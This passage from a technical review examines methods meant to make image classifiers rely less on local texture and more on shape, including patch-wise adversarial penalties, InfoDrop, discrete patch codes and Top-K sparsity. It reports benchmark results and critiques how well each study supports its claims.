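Let $g(X;\delta)$ be the output of an early layer for image $X$, usually the first layer. It is a grid of $m \times n$ locations, each holding a list of $c$ numbers computed from one small patch. The rest of the network, $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$, turns the whole grid into a prediction. The side classifier $h(\cdot\,;\phi)$ sees one location at a time and has to predict the same label $y$. With $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, the main network minimises

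$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(g(X;\delta);\theta),\,y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(X;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),\,y\big)\Big],$$

while the side classifier minimises

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(X;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The same sum appears in both lines, with opposite signs. Dividing by $mn$ keeps the penalty on the same scale as the main loss, however many locations the layer has. The main network can satisfy both terms only if the label can't be predicted from a single location but can be predicted once later layers combine several.

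In the basic version, $h$ is a single linear layer with $c \times k$ weights and $k$ biases for $k$ classes. With 64 channels and ten classes, it has 650 parameters. It applies the same parameters at every location, so it is a 1-by-1 convolution and takes little compute. Sharing parameters also suits the purpose, because grass is a local cue wherever it appears in the picture.

The layer determines what counts as local. AlexNet's first kernels are 11 pixels wide, so a penalty there applies to patches that cover about a quarter of one per cent of a 224-pixel image. Such a patch can show a colour or a bit of fur, but not a beak. Wang and colleagues tried three variants:

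- PAR-M replaces the linear side classifier with a three-layer network, which can detect more complicated patterns.
- PAR-B uses a 3-by-3 convolution, so the side classifier sees nine neighbouring locations at once.
- PAR-H attaches the side classifier to the second layer. In AlexNet, the receptive-field formula gives patches 51 pixels wide at that depth.

The network first learns the task without the penalty, then continues training with it. Wang and colleagues present this as a heuristic that matters most for larger networks such as AlexNet and ResNet. The order probably matters because the later layers of a network with random weights cannot yet combine patches, so an early penalty would remove local evidence before the network could replace it. Adding the penalty later also lets a developer apply the method to a published model.

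The penalty weight $\lambda$ needs careful tuning for a similar reason. On handwritten digits, the researchers set it to 1, though smaller values worked better. On ImageNet, a value of 1 was too strong and made accuracy drop within the first passes through the data, unless they also slowed training a great deal.

The objective penalises features that predict the label from a single patch, whether or not they are reliable. It therefore treats the grass under a cow, which is only background, the same as the canopy in a satellite picture of a forest, which is part of the forest itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower clean accuracy when local patterns do indicate the class.

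The side classifier also classifies each patch separately, although the main network can combine evidence from many patches. Suppose that each of 101 patches indicates the right one of two classes 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The side classifier would do barely better than chance, but a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. Errors on patches from the same picture aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. Still, a BagNet reaches high accuracy by adding up evidence from patches in this way, and a penalty on single patches weakens that strategy only indirectly.

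### Results from 2019

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, for 250 passes through the data, then for another 150 with the penalty added. They tested it on pictures with altered colours or textures. The two filters in the table change an image's fine patterns by altering its spatial frequencies.

| Alteration | Ordinary | PAR | PAR-M | PAR-B | PAR-H |
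|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 87.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| Negative colours | 62.8% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 62.7% |
| Random filter | 43.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Radial filter | 62.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Average | 63.9% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% |

The basic penalty raised average shifted accuracy by 2.4 points. Widening the patches didn't help, and penalising the second layer left the network slightly worse than ordinary training. In a picture only 32 pixels wide, a larger patch may contain much of the object. The "InfoDrop" in the paper's tables, which averaged 61.4% here, is Achille and Soatto's Information Dropout, not the later method with the same abbreviation.

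The second test used PACS, which contains seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average across the four held-out styles and the result for sketches alone.

| Method | Average | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.0% | 54.0% |
| PAR | 71.3% | 62.6% |
| PAR-M | 71.1% | 61.7% |
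| PAR-B | 70.8% | 61.8% |
| PAR-H | 72.1% | 64.1% |

MetaReg, the best competitor under the same training conditions, averaged 72.6%, but unlike the patch penalty, it requires style labels for the training pictures. Some of the gain over AlexNet may come from differences in training, because Wang and colleagues took the AlexNet figures from an earlier paper. Their text gives the improvement as 2%, about half of what the table shows.

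Most of the gain came from sketches, the only style in PACS without colour. Wang and colleagues point out that colour is usually a local cue and that a network tested on sketches cannot use it. A network could therefore do better on sketches just because it had stopped relying on colour, while still recognising objects by other small details.

### ImageNet-Sketch

PACS has too few classes to show whether a method works at the scale of ImageNet, so Wang and colleagues built a larger test set, ImageNet-Sketch. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, restricted the search to black and white pictures, and collected 100 results per class. They then deleted by hand any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. The finished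 set has 50,000 pictures, 50 per class, and is independent of the photographs in ImageNet's test set.

They trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet for five more passes with the penalty, and its accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. HEX, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, reached 12.92%, and the three variants of the patch penalty scored between 12.6% and 12.9%. Random convolutions, a later technique that changes the textures of training images, beat the penalty on this test.

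The two networks differed more than their totals show. Both labelled the same 5,025 sketches correctly, but AlexNet alone got another 1,098 right and the penalised network alone got 1,617. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which sketches were chosen, but the penalised network's five extra training passes could account for part of it, since the original AlexNet did not have them.

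Some of the changed answers look like a shift away from local detail. AlexNet labelled an Afghan hound as a mop and a stethoscope as a hook, whereas the penalised network labelled both correctly. The penalised network also made new mistakes, such as labelling keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often such changes occur.

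ImageNet-Sketch has outlasted the method, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses it to test whether a model can recognise objects without most of their colour and texture. Scores have risen greatly, and the best image encoders in *DINOv3* (2025) reach 71% to 72% with a linear classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

A high score no longer shows that a network has learned to recognise sketches by training on photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million web images after removing sketches, paintings and other renditions. They compared it with a CLIP trained on 57 million images drawn at random from the same collection, at least 8% of which were renditions. The two did about equally well on photographs. On seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch, average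 accuracy was 17.8% for the network trained without renditions and 39.6% for the other. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to changes in style therefore comes from having been trained on images in those styles. AlexNet's training set contained very few renditions, so its 12% is closer to a true measure of performance under distribution shift than the scores of most current models.

### Hiding the distortion instead of the label

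Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, use gradient reversal for a different target. Their Texture-Penalized Prototype Network starts from a pre-trained ResNet-50. During training, each picture is randomly left unchanged, blurred, given speckle noise or shifted in colour. A side classifier learns to predict which of these four treatments the picture had, and gradient reversal trains the ResNet to make that prediction harder.

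The network classifies by comparing parts of the image with parts it has learned. It stores five prototypes for each class, each a list of 64 numbers. For the features $z_p$ at location $p$ and a prototype $w$, the similarity is

$$s_p = \frac{z_p \cdot w}{\lVert z_p\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

which depends on the direction of the two lists and not on their size. The network averages the highest half of these similarities over all locations, to reduce the influence of the background, and a final linear layer turns the averages into a prediction. Two further loss terms draw images towards the prototypes of their own class and keep the prototypes within a class different from one another.

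For the first ten passes through the data, training updates the prototypes and the layers around them while the ResNet stays fixed. For up to 30 more passes, training also updates the ResNet, and the weight of the penalty rises gradually from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained on 20,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and tested on the cue-conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. The table covers the 450 pictures that combine the shape of one of these ten classes with the texture of another.

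| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.11% | 55.11% | 25.78% |
| ResNet-50 with the penalty | 19.11% | 48.22% | 32.67% |
| Prototypes before the penalty | 16.22% | 62.76% | 21.02% |
| Prototypes with the penalty | 29.82% | 29.73% | 40.45% |
| Vision transformer | 33.78% | 39.78% | 26.44% |

The complete network's shape bias is 50%, compared with 26% for the ResNet-50, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Texture answers fell by 25 points, but fewer than 11 of those points went to the correct shape, and the rest became other wrong answers. With the penalty alone, the ResNet-50 classified 86 out of 450 pictures by shape, exactly as many as before, so it got everything it stopped classifying by texture wrong in some other way. As Kim and colleagues objected, shape bias hides such errors.

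In a second test, a familiar texture covered a shape from outside the ten classes. The ResNet-50 chose the texture's class in 70% of cases and the complete network in 40%. This result needs the same caution, because none of the ten classes was correct for these pictures and the lower rate shows only that the complete network made different mistakes.

Anilkumar Girija and colleagues conclude that the prototypes and the penalty work best together, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They saved the network in the third row after the first ten passes, before the ResNet had changed at all. The complete network adds the penalty, but it also had up to 30 more passes in which every layer could learn from blurred, noisy and recoloured pictures. Training on such pictures may reduce reliance on texture even without a side classifier. The comparison lacks a prototype network trained for as long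 as the complete network, on the same distorted pictures, with the penalty's weight set to zero.

The other comparisons are also uneven. The figures for the prototype networks are averages over five runs, but those for the ResNet-50 with and without the penalty come from single runs. The vision transformer had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers mapped its predictions to the ten broader classes without retraining it.

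They also added speckle noise to the cue-conflict pictures. At the strongest setting, the complete network classified 48% of the pictures by shape, the transformer 46% and the ResNet-50 35%. However, the complete network had already trained on speckle, which was one of the four training treatments. At a medium setting, the unchanged ResNet-50's shape score rose from 19% to 41%, presumably because the noise hid the misleading texture.

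### What the distortion penalty targets

The random treatment is unrelated to the label, so in Achille and Soatto's terms it is a nuisance, not a shortcut. The penalty can affect texture only indirectly. Blurring removes fine detail, so features that depend heavily on fine detail will differ between sharp and blurred pictures, and the side classifier can use this difference to detect the blurring. To remove this difference, the network has to rely less on fine detail.

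The penalty does not discourage a classifier from using a texture that survives the treatments. A zebra's broad stripes remain visible after mild blurring, and so does a stretch of sand or water behind an animal. The tortoise classifier could therefore still rely on the background, even though the background is a local cue.

The penalty doesn't limit patches either, because the side classifier uses the last stage's features averaged over the image, and each of those features can already draw on most of the picture. The final comparison with prototypes also averages over locations, so shuffling the locations would not change the prediction. If the network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, the ResNet has to encode that arrangement before the comparison. More shape answers on cue-conflict pictures don't show that the network uses it, since shape bias can rise without any improvement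 on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues.

### Hidden from the side classifier, or gone?

Both methods treat a cue as gone when the side classifier fails to detect it. But the encoder can also defeat this classifier by storing the cue in a form it can't read. Suppose the encoder stores the background of a tortoise photograph in two on-off units, which match when the background is land and differ when it is water. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone carries any information about the background, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can do no better than give each class a probability of one half. A later layer with a few nonlinear units can still recover the background perfectly by comparing the two.

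The side classifier in the basic patch penalty is linear, unlike the rest of the main network. PAR-M uses a nonlinear side classifier instead, but it did only slightly better than the linear version on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on PACS and ImageNet-Sketch.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the side classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 patches, where chance is 10%. It fell from about 20% before the penalty to about 15% afterwards. The classifier therefore kept about half its advantage over chance, even though the first layer was being trained to reduce its accuracy, and a new classifier might have done better.

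Elazar and Goldberg tested a new classifier of this kind on text. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while using a side classifier to hide the author's race, which they inferred from dialect. The side classifier ended at 49% accuracy, about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56%. Without the penalty it had reached 64.5%, so the penalty had removed only some of the information. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the fresh classifier scored between 57% and 63%. One probable reason is that the encoder keeps changing in response to the original side classifier during training, while the fresh one trains on a fixed encoder. Larger side classifiers, heavier penalties and several side classifiers at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

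*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of leak in networks that predict age. The leak was usually smaller when the penalty was stronger. According to the paper, leaks are especially likely when the side classifier has limited capacity or when the hidden attribute correlates with the label, as a shortcut does.

The closest evidence for images comes from Müller and Berens (2026), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks on three tasks in which a shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images, then tested them on images where the match was reversed. The shortcuts were the thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and an artificial filter that removed one band of fine detail from retinal scans. The side classifier tried to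 predict the shortcut, so the researchers needed to know what it was. The first two columns of the table give the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last two show how often a new nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the shortcut from the features the network used for its main task. Guessing would score 50% on both measures.

| Shortcut | Reversed test, ordinary | Reversed test, gradient reversal | Shortcut readable, ordinary | Shortcut readable, gradient reversal |
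|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of digits | 88% | 96% | 80% | 59% |
| Patient's sex | 46% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Filter on retinal scans | 74% | 93% | 84% | 76% |

On every task, gradient reversal helped but still left the shortcut readable. A method that estimates and minimises the mutual information between the features for the label and those for the shortcut reduced readability to 48–53%, and scored 98%, 85% and 97% on the reversed tests. Repeating the rarer combinations of label and shortcut in training scored 97%, 84% and 90%, clearly beating gradient reversal on the X-rays.

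A network doesn't necessarily use all the information that remains in its features. After gradient reversal, the filter on the retinal scans was the most readable shortcut, yet the network did almost as well on the reversed test for the scans as on the one for digits. A fresh classifier can therefore show that a cue remains in the features, but accuracy on changed images is the better measure of whether the network still uses it.

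Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a model can also keep using the cue. They prove, for linear classifiers on fixed features, that the side classifier can perform the same on an encoder that keeps the unwanted feature as on one that has dropped it, and that the encoder that keeps it can reach a lower combined loss. In tests on text, the penalty even made a classifier that had ignored the unwanted feature start to rely on it. The proof concerns a side classifier that predicts a separate attribute, such as gender, so it doesn't carry over directly to the patch penalty, whose side classifier predicts the label.

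Another recent penalty shows that a side classifier's low accuracy can be weak evidence that the network has discarded a shortcut. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, classified damage in 9,674 images of kidney tissue while trying to hide which of four stains the laboratory had used. They subtracted the stain classifier's loss from the total, which pushed that classifier's accuracy below chance. The network's uncertainty about the damage rose from about 0.06 to 0.5, but it did not classify damage more accurately. As they write the loss, the stain classifier itself is trained to make errors, whereas in gradient reversal it is still trained to identify the stain correctly.

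Their alternative rewards the stain classifier for giving all four stains equal probability. This kept its accuracy at chance without harming the main task. But a stain classifier that never learns to recognise stains can give equal probabilities whatever the features contain, so chance accuracy doesn't show that the features have lost the stain information. Even if they had, the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit, because the ordinary network hadn't been using the stain as a shortcut.

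How strong such a penalty should be depends on whether the cue it removes is a shortcut. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes a related method that finds and suppresses simple features in a network's early layers. It warns that the simplest feature may be the best, and recommends choosing the amount of suppression based on how well the network generalises. For a shortcut, that means measuring accuracy on images where the shortcut fails.

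## Can a network filter out texture as it processes an image?

A side classifier can push a network away from a cue only if it can detect that cue. Researchers have also tried filtering the information inside the network so that later layers receive less texture, by dropping patches that resemble their surroundings, replacing patches with entries from a fixed list, or deleting weak responses. A related method leaves the information in place but makes the network less sensitive to parts of the image it already uses little. None of these methods tests whether a cue is reliable.

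### Texture as the unsurprising part of an image

In *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues based InfoDrop on the fact that texture repeats. A square of lawn looks much like the squares around it, whereas a square containing the tip of a cow's ear does not. They took the idea from models of human eye movements, in which people tend to look at parts of a scene that differ from their surroundings.

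Self-information measures this kind of surprise. An event with probability $q$ has self-information $-\log q$, so an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Entropy, which the information bottleneck uses, is the average self-information over all possible events.

To calculate the self-information of a patch, one needs to know how probable that patch is at its place in the image. Shi and colleagues estimate this from the patches around it. They assume that all the patches in a neighbourhood come from the same distribution and give each neighbour a similarity score between 0 and 1. For patch $p_j$ with neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_j$, the estimate is

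$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(p_j) = -\log \sum_{p' \in \mathcal{N}_j} e^{-\lVert p_j - p' \rVert^2 / 2h^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The neighbourhood in their experiments was a block of 7 by 7 positions, including the patch itself. The bandwidth $h$, which they set to 1, determines how close two patches must be to count as similar. An identical neighbour adds 1 to the sum and a very different one adds almost nothing, so the sum roughly counts the similar patches. The more similar patches there are, the lower the patch's self-information.

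InfoDrop's calculation does not use the class label. It acts on repeated patterns whether or not they help predict the class, whereas the patch penalty of Wang and colleagues acts on any information about the class in a single patch. Flat areas and fur score low, while edges, corners and small distinctive details such as an animal's eyes score high.

### How InfoDrop chooses what to drop

Each unit in a convolutional layer computes its output from one patch of the layer's input. During training, InfoDrop sets some of these outputs to zero, choosing unit $j$ with a probability

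$$r_j \propto e^{-\hat{\mathcal{I}}(p_j)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice depends on self-information. Substituting the estimate for $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$ gives a simpler form:

$$r_j \propto \Big(\sum_{p' \in \mathcal{N}_j} e^{-\lVert p_j - p' \rVert^2 / 2h^2}\Big)^{1/T}.$$

At a temperature of 1, a unit whose patch has six times as many look-alikes is therefore six times as likely to be chosen.

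The algorithm makes a fixed number of draws in each channel and sets every unit it draws to zero. It can draw the same unit more than once, so some units are never drawn even when the number of draws equals the number of units.

Suppose, with invented distances, that a channel has 100 positions, 90 in a cat's fur and 10 on its outline. A fur patch lies at distance 1 from each of its 48 neighbours. Each neighbour contributes $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the sum is $1 + 48 \times 0.607 \approx 30.1$. A patch on the outline resembles only the six other patches along the same stretch of outline, also at distance 1, while the remaining 42 lie at distance 4 and contribute almost nothing. Its sum is about 4.65. The outline patch has 1.87 nats, or 2.7 bits, more self-information than the fur patch. With 100 draws, the chance that InfoDrop sets a unit to zero is:

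| Temperature | Fur | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 3% |
| 1 | 67% | 16% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| Infinite | 63% | 63% |

At an infinite temperature, every unit is equally likely to be dropped, so the method becomes ordinary dropout. As the temperature approaches zero, the method drops only units whose patches have the least self-information, such as those in an area of solid colour.

Shi and colleagues used a temperature of only 0.03 when they trained on photographs for their main test of distribution shift. If the cat sat in front of a plain wall, a wall patch would match all 48 neighbours exactly and have a sum of 49. At that temperature, each draw would be about 11 million times as likely to pick a given wall patch as a given fur patch. Distances in real photographs will differ, but at settings like this the filter may remove plain coloured surfaces much more than fur.

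After training with the filter, Shi and colleagues remove it and train the network further on unfiltered images. The filter changes the statistics of each layer's output, so a network trained only on filtered images might do badly without this step. Because the finished network classifies images without the filter, any reduced reliance on texture has to come from what it learned. But the extra training could also let the network learn texture again, since unfiltered images contain it.

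### What InfoDrop achieved

Shi and colleagues tested whether the network had become more dependent on shape by cutting photographs into squares and shuffling them. The photographs came from PACS, a dataset that also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table shows how much accuracy each network kept, as a share of its original accuracy.

| Grid | Ordinary network | InfoDrop |
|---|---|---|
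| 2 by 2 | 99.16% | 95.37% |
| 3 by 3 | 97.60% | 89.03% |
| 4 by 4 | 92.99% | 79.90% |

The larger losses suggest that the InfoDrop network used more information that spans more than one square. However, InfoDrop trains a network to rely more on edges, so the artificial edges between shuffled squares may reduce its accuracy more. Shi and colleagues didn't control for these edges, so they can't separate the effect of the edges from the effect of losing the arrangement. The InfoDrop network also kept about 80% of its accuracy with the 4-by-4 grid, so it could still recognise most of these pictures without their overall layout.

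InfoDrop's largest gain under distribution shift came from training on photographs and testing on sketches, where a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.73% to 54.31%. On cartoons it rose from 34.34% to 41.40%, and on art paintings only from 73.68% to 74.07%. The smaller ResNet-18 improved from 33.60% to 48.36% on sketches according to the paper's appendix, a gain of almost 15 points, but the main text gives the gain in the same test as 6.09 points. InfoDrop also raised accuracy on photographs from 32.34% to 44.25% after training on sketches.

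InfoDrop's gains were small or absent in most tests that didn't involve sketches. After training on cartoons, it slightly lowered accuracy on both photographs and paintings. As with the patch penalty, the gains on sketches may come from less reliance on colour rather than better use of global structure. With an AlexNet trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, InfoDrop averaged 75.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the best version of the patch penalty under the same training conditions. On sketches alone, InfoDrop scored 70.6% and the patch penalty 64.6%.

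One comparison supports dropping units in repetitive patches rather than at random. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet classes had to sort bird photographs into five new species after seeing one example of each. It scored 35.24% without dropout, 35.54% with ordinary dropout, which drops units at random, and 37.89% with InfoDrop at a temperature of 1. InfoDrop's improvement of 2.65 percentage points is small, but ordinary dropout improved the score by only 0.30 points.

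Results on damaged images followed a clearer pattern. The table shows accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, after various alterations.

| Alteration | Ordinary network | InfoDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 66.4% | 69.6% |
| Impulse noise | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Snow | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| Zoom blur | 62.9% | 58.6% |

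Shi and colleagues suggest that noise mainly corrupts texture, whereas blur distorts shapes. Their paper is inconsistent about how severe the noise and blur were, giving the mildest of five levels in one place and the strongest in another.

InfoDrop gave almost no protection against strong adversarial attacks, which search for small pixel changes that make a network fail. When an attack on CIFAR-10 could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, InfoDrop raised accuracy from 55.26% to 59.35%. With a limit of 8, accuracy was 0.01% for the ordinary network and 0.03% with InfoDrop.

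InfoDrop works best in early layers. When Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on sketches and tested it on art paintings, accuracy was 27.3% without InfoDrop and 29.1% with it in the first layer. Extending InfoDrop to the first residual block, a group of layers whose input is added to their output, raised accuracy to 31.1%. Extending it further lowered accuracy to about 29%. Units in later layers respond to larger and more abstract features, so zeroing one may remove part of an object instead of a patch of texture.

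### Checks by other researchers

The improvements are hard to interpret because networks trained to avoid texture give unstable results. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) used a common test to compare several such training methods, including InfoDrop, with an ordinary ResNet-50. The test images included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with altered textures. Accuracy on them varied a lot between runs of the same method, and even between versions saved at different points in one run that did equally well on ordinary images.

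This variation makes it easy to report a gain that another run wouldn't reproduce. Developers who save the network after each pass through the training data and report the version that scores best on the changed images will get too optimistic a result. Kalischek and colleagues instead used statistical tests to compare methods across several runs and datasets, and found none that beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on the texture datasets.

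The overall test ranks the methods on each dataset, so it can miss a real improvement when there are few datasets or when a method helps with only one kind of picture. InfoDrop may therefore still help on sketches, but the result means that a single large gain on PACS is weak evidence of a general benefit.

The evidence for InfoDrop also comes from older convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues used AlexNet, a four-layer network and two ResNets, and Kalischek and colleagues used a ResNet-50. The method could be adapted to a transformer's patches, but these experiments don't show what effect it would have there, particularly in a network already trained on hundreds of millions of images.

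### Replacing patches with codes

InfoDrop removes information only during training. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a permanent limit on the input of a vision transformer. The method replaces the usual list of numbers for each image patch with an entry from a codebook, a fixed-size set of learned patterns.

An encoder network first turns the contents of patch $x$ into a list of numbers, $z_e(x)$. The method then picks the nearest of the $K$ codebook entries $V_1, \dots, V_K$:

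$$z = \arg\min_{j}\ \lVert z_e(x) - V_j \rVert.$$

Only the chosen entry goes on to the transformer. Two patches of grass with slightly different blades will often get the same entry, in which case the transformer can't tell them apart. A small change to a patch has no effect unless it makes a different entry the closest one to the encoder's output.

The codebook severely limits the information kept from each patch. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 colour values, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. With 1,024 codebook entries, identifying the chosen entry takes 10 bits, so the codes for all 196 patches of a 224 by 224 pixel image take 1,960 bits. Unlike the trainable information bottleneck, which penalises each bit, the codebook sets a maximum for each patch.

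Training has two stages:

1. The encoder, the codebook and a decoder learn to rebuild images from their codes. This stage uses no labels.
2. Mao and colleagues fix the encoder and train a transformer to classify images from the codes. The patterns in the codebook can still change, but the assignment of patches to entries can't.

The codebook therefore keeps what is useful for rebuilding an image rather than for recognising its class. When Mao and colleagues decoded the codes back into pictures, the objects generally kept their shapes but the decoder added new surface detail, for example in a cat's eye. The codes also lost text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects. In one picture the manufacturer's logo vanished from a car wheel, which could help if the logo was a shortcut. In another, the codes missed some small whales, which were the object to be recognised.

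To recover some of this detail, Mao and colleagues also tried a version that adds a short list of numbers computed directly from each patch's pixels. The table compares both versions with an ordinary transformer of the same basic design. All were trained on ImageNet with the same image alterations.

| Test | Ordinary | Codes only | Codes and pixels | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.6% | 39.1% | 34.6% | 25.5% |
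| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 38.2% | 48.8% | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | 10.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| Unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | 28.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% | 28.4% |
| Unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers | 16.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | 53.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 57.6% |

The last column is a control. The encoder adds an extra network, which might have produced the gains even without the codebook. To test this, Mao and colleagues gave the transformer continuous features from a convolutional network with the same architecture as the encoder. They tried six sizes, and the column shows the best result for each test. The continuous features brought almost no benefit and made results worse on most tests.

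This is good evidence that the codes matter, though the control may differ in more than whether its features are discrete. Mao and colleagues describe the continuous features as global, so these features may summarise the whole image instead of giving a continuous version of each patch's code. A closer comparison would use the encoder's output for each patch just before the codebook replaces it.

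The gains were largest on pictures that change texture and colour but keep shape, and codes alone worked best on these. Adding pixels reduced that gain somewhat but also reduced errors on corrupted images. Some of the benefit remained with more training data. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection about 11 times as large, codes alone raised accuracy on sketches from 37.8% to 44.7%. But on the unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 36.6% with codes alone and to 45.0% with codes and pixels. Objects in those photographs are often small, and codes lose most on small objects.

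### Do the codes make arrangement matter?

The transformer with codes and pixels had a shape bias of 62%, compared with 42% for the ordinary transformer and about 30% for the one with continuous features. But the visual anagrams showed that shape bias can rise without any improvement in recognising arrangements.

A better test is to remove the position embedding, because without it a transformer receives the patches as an unordered collection. Mao and colleagues trained networks with and without position embeddings and compared them.

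| Network and test | With position | Without position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 78.7% | 76.5% |
| Codes and pixels, ImageNet | 79.5% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary, sketches | 28.6% | 15.2% |
| Codes and pixels, sketches | 34.6% | 6.6% |

The ordinary transformer hardly needed position information to classify ImageNet photographs, so most of its evidence must have come from individual patches. The network with codes lost 23 points without it, as one would expect if each patch carries too little information to identify the class and the network has to combine patches by position.

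The test doesn't show how far apart those patches are. A network needs position to relate an elephant's trunk to its feet, but also to join two neighbouring patches that each contain half an eye. It could therefore depend heavily on position and still recognise only small parts. Because the encoder is a convolutional network, a patch's code can also reflect what lies just outside that patch, so the limit of 10 bits per patch is not a strict limit on local features.

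Mao and colleagues tested transformers and related designs from 2020 and 2021. More recent encoders also turn images into codes, but their developers usually want to keep more of the image. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) describes encoders that give each patch entries from several codebooks to increase capacity, whereas a bottleneck limits it. Some newer encoders produce a sequence of codes with no spatial layout, according to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026), so removing position wouldn't test the same thing. The same paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had studied how well such encoders withstand adversarial attack. Many small random changes to an image leave its codes unchanged, but an attacker can look for a change that moves a patch from one entry to another.

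### Keeping only the strongest responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, proposed a simpler filter. In the visual cortex of macaques, only 4 to 6 of roughly 1,000 neurons respond strongly to any given natural image. The researchers imposed a similar limit on convolutional networks. For each channel, their Top-K rule keeps the $K$ responses with the largest absolute values across the image and sets the others to zero:

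$$\tilde{x}_{c,j} = \begin{cases} x_{c,j} & \text{if } |x_{c,j}| \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest in channel } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has 1,000 positions and Top-K keeps 20%, the 200 strongest responses pass and the other 800 become zero. InfoDrop would drop a strong response to fur if the fur around it looked the same, but Top-K keeps any response among the 200 strongest. Unlike InfoDrop, Top-K also stays active when the network classifies new images.

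Li and colleagues generated pictures to match either the strong or the weak responses inside a trained VGG-16, to see what each contained. Pictures matched to the strong responses showed the main structures of the scene, while those matched to the weak responses looked like local texture. This comparison relies on inspecting a few examples, but it explains why deleting weak responses might favour shape.

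Adding the filter to a trained AlexNet or VGG-16 raised its shape bias without retraining. When the filter kept 10% or 20% of the responses, the networks matched or exceeded the vision transformers in the comparison. The results varied widely between classes. For the class-by-class results, Li and colleagues showed the best of several degrees of sparsity, which makes the effect look more consistent than it would with one setting chosen in advance.

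Shape bias is also unreliable here, because a filter that deletes most responses may cause many wrong answers, which the formula leaves out. Kim and colleagues also point out that some of the 16 classes in the standard pictures, such as boats and cars, have plain metal surfaces that give little information about the class, so a network may fail to name the texture even if it relies on texture elsewhere.

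Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s with the filter on two sets of ten ImageNet classes and tested them on repainted photographs, in which the original texture no longer indicated the class. Keeping 20% of the responses in one layer raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other. Wrong answers can't inflate these accuracies. But Li and colleagues chose classes with distinctive shapes, which favours a method meant to strengthen the network's use of shape.

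In a further experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the surviving responses in each channel with their average, so later layers received the locations of the strong responses but not their individual strengths. Accuracy on repainted photographs was 56.8% for the first set of classes and 53.1% for the second, where it was little better than with ordinary training. They conclude that the locations matter more than the exact strengths, but only the results for the first set clearly support this.

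### Does sparsity make a network sensitive to arrangement?

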